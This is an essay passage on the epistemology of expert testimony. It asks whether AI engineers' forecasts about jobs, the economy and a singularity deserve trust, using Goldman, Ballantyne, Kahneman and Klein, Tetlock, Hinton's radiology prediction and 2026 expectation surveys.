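Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best evidence laypeople have for judging that expert. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else can follow the calculations. No singularity has happened yet, so listeners have to judge singularity forecasters by their record on smaller questions.

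Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they influence each other. Suppose an expert accepts a kind of claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A listener who gave such a claim a 50% chance should raise that to 67% on learning that the expert accepts it. If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, the probability should rise to 80%. If the second expert merely repeats the first, it should stay at 67%, however many others do the same. The agreement of engineers who work at one company and study the same internal charts falls between these two cases.

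*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later criticism of this approach, argues that judging the people who testify won't reliably leave non-experts with better-justified beliefs. That is a good reason to examine the forecast itself as well as the person making it.

#### Kinds of expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans looked at who should contribute to technical decisions that affect the public. They distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to have a useful conversation with people who contribute to it.

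Collins and Evans took their main example from the sociologist Brian Wynne. Radioactive fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in northern England. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater moved across the hills. In some respects they had more contributory expertise than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans pointed out that the two groups could have combined their knowledge if the scientists had learned how to listen to the farmers, even if the farmers never learned radiation science.

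They also concluded that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism. By this standard, an AI engineer who forecasts the future of nursing is a layperson, though the engineer could acquire interactional expertise by spending time with nurses. A nurse who has used AI on a hospital ward is an expert on part of the question.

#### Regularity and feedback

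The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often professional intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was excellent. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

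Chess players and fire commanders meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, because they have almost nothing reliable to learn from. Their confidence does not show whether they are right, since a mistaken intuition can feel exactly like a sound one.

Most professionals are skilled at only some of the tasks they take on, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. An engineer who trains AI models can often see within hours or days whether a change helped, but has to wait fourteen years for a single result when forecasting employment in 2040. Careful calculation might partly make up for this lack of feedback, since the two conditions apply to intuition, but it also needs tested assumptions.

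#### Epistemic trespassing

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls Pauling's claim epistemic trespassing, which means passing judgement in a field where one lacks competence.

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, was more concerned with the less obvious case of "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields to answer well. Explaining why the dinosaurs died out, for instance, requires palaeontology, geology and climate science. The future of society after superhuman AI is an extreme example of such a question. An economist or political scientist who answers it alone is trespassing outside their expertise as much as an engineer is.

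Ballantyne thinks experts who judge questions in another field should usually either learn that field or answer only the part of the question that falls within their own. They can also make a conditional claim. For example, an engineer might say that if economists are right about how quickly firms adopt software, a certain kind of office work will have changed by 2035.

He considers three defences a trespasser might offer: the other field contains nothing relevant, the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, or the trespasser's skills carry over. He thinks each is sometimes true but that few trespassers have good reason to believe it. Skills do carry over when the same principle applies in both situations. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when experimenters changed the target's depth. It is much less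 clear that anything an engineer learns from training a neural network also applies to parliaments.

The weakest step in Vinge's argument is the assumption that superhuman machines' abilities will settle every question about human affairs. Singularity forecasters could rely on it to dismiss other fields as irrelevant, arguing that the machines will sweep aside every human institution and so nobody needs to understand institutions to forecast what follows. Even this defence doesn't cover the years before such machines exist, when parliaments, courts and employers will still be making decisions.

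The economics writer Noah Smith objects to the idea of epistemic trespassing. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a serious problem because a profession can claim a subject without being good at it. For example, the people with the best claim to long-range political forecasting may have no skill at it.

### Five forecasts in one

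Altman's forecast that whole classes of jobs will disappear combines at least five claims, and different people know about each.

| Claim | What would have to be true | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can do all the important tasks in the job reliably | AI engineers, with people who do the job |
| Cost | AI is cheaper than a worker, including the cost of checking its mistakes | Engineers for computing, employers for the rest |
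| Adoption | Employers reorganise around AI and customers accept it | Managers, economists and historians of technology |
| Institutions | Licensing, liability and insurance rules allow it | Lawyers, regulators and insurers |
| Politics | Governments do not block it or pay to preserve the jobs | Political scientists, elected politicians and campaigners |

An engineer could be certain of the first two claims and still have little reason to be confident about the jobs. If each of the other three claims has a 70% chance of being true when the claims before it are true, the chance that all three are true is about 34%.

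The claims can also depend on each other. A law that requires a human signature makes AI more expensive, and a cheap, popular product may persuade politicians to change the law. Someone therefore has to assess the claims together, and no profession trains people to do that for superhuman AI. The best person for this might be an engineer with enough interactional expertise to question lawyers and employers, or a lawyer or employer who has learned enough about AI.

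### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

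Both periods have now passed, and the profession grew. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025 that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. In May 2025, The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

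His claim about capability was partly right. Within a year or so, researchers built software that matched radiologists at spotting certain conditions in tests, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. But most checked for only one or a few conditions, and many did worse on scans from hospitals not represented in their training data.

He was also wrong to infer that software able to read images would replace radiologists. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as advising doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Even if software did all the interpretation instantly and perfectly, each radiologist could handle only about 1.6 times as many cases. If faster and cheaper scans led doctors to order 1.6 times as many, hospitals would need as many radiologists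 as before. Rules on liability and payment also favoured having a doctor read each scan.

A hospital manager could have explained much of this to Hinton in 2016. His advice could also have done harm. Radiologists take many years to train, so if medical schools had followed it, hospitals would have had too few in the 2020s.

Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists doesn't prove that engineers are usually wrong about jobs, since people remember famous mistakes and forget duller forecasts that came true. AI may still replace many radiologists. But the mistake is a reason to trust Hinton more on some subjects than on others. His 2026 warning about the automation of AI research concerns work he has done for decades, so his mistake about hospitals is weak evidence against it.

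### What engineers know that others do not

AI engineers can see unreleased systems, which can make a big difference to a forecast. This access probably helps explain why the head of Google DeepMind predicted when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem much more accurately than outside experts did.

Engineers also know why the trends exist. Someone who has trained a large model knows whether the last improvement came from better data, more chips or a new method, and so has some idea of what could stop the next one. Popper asked forecasters to keep track of the conditions that a trend depends on.

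Turing, Good, Vinge and Moravec also took superhuman machines seriously decades before most economists or political scientists did. They deserve credit for this, but in hindsight it is easy to pick out the people who noticed early. Herbert Simon also noticed early, but his twenty-year forecast failed badly.

People who run AI companies also have an advantage in forecasting because they help decide what happens. When a chief executive says the company will release an AI accountant next year, this is partly a forecast and partly a plan. That advantage doesn't extend to predicting how the product will affect society, just as a builder can give a good estimate of when a house will be finished but can't predict whether the family who move in will be happy.

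These advantages mainly concern capability and cost, and some of them don't last. For example, seeing a model six months before the public does helps a lot in forecasting next year but very little in forecasting 2045.

### Why engineers go wrong about society

According to Kahneman and Klein, engineers and other professionals who work with standard methods and clear feedback typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. If they are right, the engineers who make sweeping forecasts about society are not typical, and journalists who ask engineers about the future of democracy will hear from the few who are willing to answer.

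#### One cause for everything

The economist Benjamin Moll thinks AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the technology industry to the whole economy. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that he compares this to a mistake industry insiders made in Germany's 2022 gas crisis. German industrialists warned that losing Russian gas would wreck the economy. Moll and other economists calculated that the loss would be painful but manageable, because firms would switch fuels or import the products that took the most gas to make. Russia cut off the gas, and the economy stagnated but did not collapse.

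The industrialists knew far more about chemical plants than Moll did, but they were wrong about how everyone else would respond. AI engineers could make the same kind of mistake and be too optimistic, by overlooking the shortages that hold back growth, or too pessimistic, by overlooking the new work that people find when machines take over the old.

#### Money and self-selection

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Interests can affect which questions researchers ask and how they interpret unclear results, so this difference could arise without anyone lying. He also warns that researchers across a whole field may exaggerate their evidence to win funding, in which case agreement within the field is less reassuring.

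People who work at AI companies often own shares in them, and forecasts of enormous growth make those shares more valuable. Some also forecast mass unemployment or human extinction. These forecasts are unlike ordinary advertising, but they do suggest that the product is powerful. A financial interest is a reason to give a forecast less weight, but not to believe the opposite.

Self-selection could produce broad agreement within AI companies without any dishonesty. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 engineers expect superhuman AI within ten years. If all 1,000 join AI companies, along with 300 of the other 9,000, about 77% of the companies' engineers will expect it, compared with 10% of the profession. Their agreement would mostly reflect who chose to work there. In Field and colleagues' interviews, company researchers were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were. Self-selection might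 explain the difference, but so might financial incentives or the companies' access to better information.

### Whether social scientists do better

Between the 1980s and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the forecasts of 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Such people might seem to be the proper authorities on the future of society. Most of his questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. The experts gave each outcome a probability, producing about 82,000 estimates.

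Tetlock reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Outcomes they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Specialists in a region predicted events there no better than experts on other subjects did, although both groups beat university students who had read a short briefing.

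Kahneman and Klein attribute experts' failed forecasts to the difficulty of predicting history rather than to the experts themselves. They point out that chance decided whether Hitler, Stalin and Mao were conceived as boys or girls. If all three had been girls, the twentieth century would have taken another course, but nobody can work out which.

Among the experts Tetlock studied, those he called "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea, made worse forecasts than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of politics, medicine and religion that rest on the falling price of computing.

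The Forecasting Collaborative ran a more recent test, published in 2023. In May 2020, 86 teams, mostly of social scientists, received several years of past data and made monthly forecasts for the following year. They made 359 forecasts on topics including life satisfaction, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias in the United States. In a second round six months later, 120 teams made 546 forecasts.

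On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as ones that assumed the future would match the past average or the latest trend would continue. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. But teams did better if they had expertise in the topic, drew on several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

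The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year to forecast, and twelve months of survey results are very different from a century of history. Still, they make it hard to argue that people should ignore engineers and ask sociologists what society will be like in 2045. Social scientists have more to offer on the separate claims within a forecast. For example, an economic historian knows how long factories took to adopt electric motors, which is useful even if she can't predict the next election.

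Some of the decisions are about what society should do rather than what will happen. Collins and Evans separate what people contribute as experts from their rights as citizens. Engineers may know best whether AI can teach children to read, but each of them has one vote, like everyone else, on whether schools should let it.

### What each group expects in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but expected very different things by 2030.

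| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your present work by 2030? | 5% of workers yes | Over half yes |
| What share of your working hours could AI cover by 2030? (average) | 28% | 75% |
| Does AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less? | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |
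| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

An economy growing at 17.1% a year would double in about four and a half years. The researchers derived this rate by putting the respondents' answers into an economic model; the respondents did not forecast it themselves. Beliefs about how much time AI saves explained the largest share of the gap between the two groups.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was similar. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do, not about how the economy works. If so, the disagreement is on the subject the staff know best, which is a reason to take them seriously. But it also means they have no special theory of society to offer, since they share the public's assumptions about employment, which could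 be wrong.

Both groups could also be right about their own jobs. Anthropic's staff do a lot of coding and analysis, which AI is unusually good at, while the public includes carers, drivers and cooks. A figure of 75% for a programmer is therefore compatible with 28% for a cook. Applying the programmer's figure to the whole economy would be the mistaken extrapolation that Moll warned about.

Other surveys show that experts can expect more from AI and still worry less about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 73% of AI experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Both groups expected AI to harm elections and personal relationships. The experts may understand the medical uses better, but AI's effect on jobs also depends on employers and customers. People who chose to work on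 AI were also probably more hopeful about it from the start.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the typical expert said 2050 and the typical superforecaster 2047. An Anthropic employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 could accept these much later dates because the panel's test is harder. AI could make such a discovery while still being worse than good lawyers or therapists. The panel has some authority because its members' forecasts get scored, but its outside experts have so far tended to underestimate how fast AI's abilities would grow.

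#### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect large changes, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. They argue that methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change how they work and be especially cautious where mistakes could kill someone. Their main historical example is electricity. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

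Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists writing about economic history, so they are trespassing too. Ballantyne would probably accept how they do it, since they draw on economists' research and say which stage each claim is about.

Business spending gives some support to their view. Fortune reports that 56.1% of the businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp were paying for AI in August 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points in a month. At that pace, it would take about seven years to reach 90%. But the figure counts a firm that pays for one subscription the same as a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI, so it doesn't measure how deeply businesses use the technology.

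The electricity example might also mislead, because an AI system might help a company to reorganise, which an electric motor could not do. And slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't necessarily delay an intelligence explosion, because AI companies can adopt their own products as soon as these work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger as a forecast of how daily life will change than of how AI research will go.

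### A religious hope in technical dress

Some critics think singularity forecasts have more to do with hope than with expertise. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, the novelist David Brin placed the idea in a long tradition of seeking a higher state of existence. Earlier generations had sought it through prayer or good conduct, while later ones, often with some contempt for the society around them, put their faith in Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics, nuclear power or space colonies. In the same discussion, More wrote that the singularity combined the excitement of technology with Christian hopes for the end of the world and a perfect age to follow.

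The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann also accused believers in the singularity of wishful thinking and of being seduced by extrapolation in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). His earlier paper *If and Then* (2007) describes one way this happens. A writer begins with something that might happen, such as machines improving themselves, and goes on to discuss its consequences. By the end, the writer treats the possibility as something readers must prepare for now, without having given any further reason to expect it.

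Nordmann's criticism of careless forecasts is fair, but people can have good reason to prepare for something unlikely. His criticism applies only to writers who treat a hypothetical as fact, which Chalmers did not do.

The idea's religious flavour did not lead Brin or More to reject it. More thought its emotional appeal was a reason to examine it carefully, and he questioned its assumptions one by one. Brin thought a singularity was highly likely, partly because he found the alternative too awful to accept. That reason is a wish rather than evidence, and it is inconsistent with the warning he had just given about the power of such wishes.

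Vinge was unusually open about his motives. He suspected he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and he thought any thinker who denied having a bias was at least self-deceiving. Yudkowsky had argued in the same discussion that the singularity was good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge badly wanted to agree. But he noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true, though he added that "sometimes the combo assertion is true".

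He was right that a motive can't make a claim false. People longed to fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and their longing was not evidence that the Wright brothers would fail. Armstrong and Sotala also found that the dates forecasters chose fit poorly with the idea that they are mainly hoping to be saved from death. Vinge's forecast offered little comfort, since it included the end of the human era.

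A forecaster's motives matter more when listeners have only the forecaster's judgement to go on. Anyone can examine Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, so it doesn't matter whether he hoped for one or feared it. But someone who says that superhuman AI feels about ten years away has given no argument to examine, so listeners have good reason to ask what that person wants to be true.
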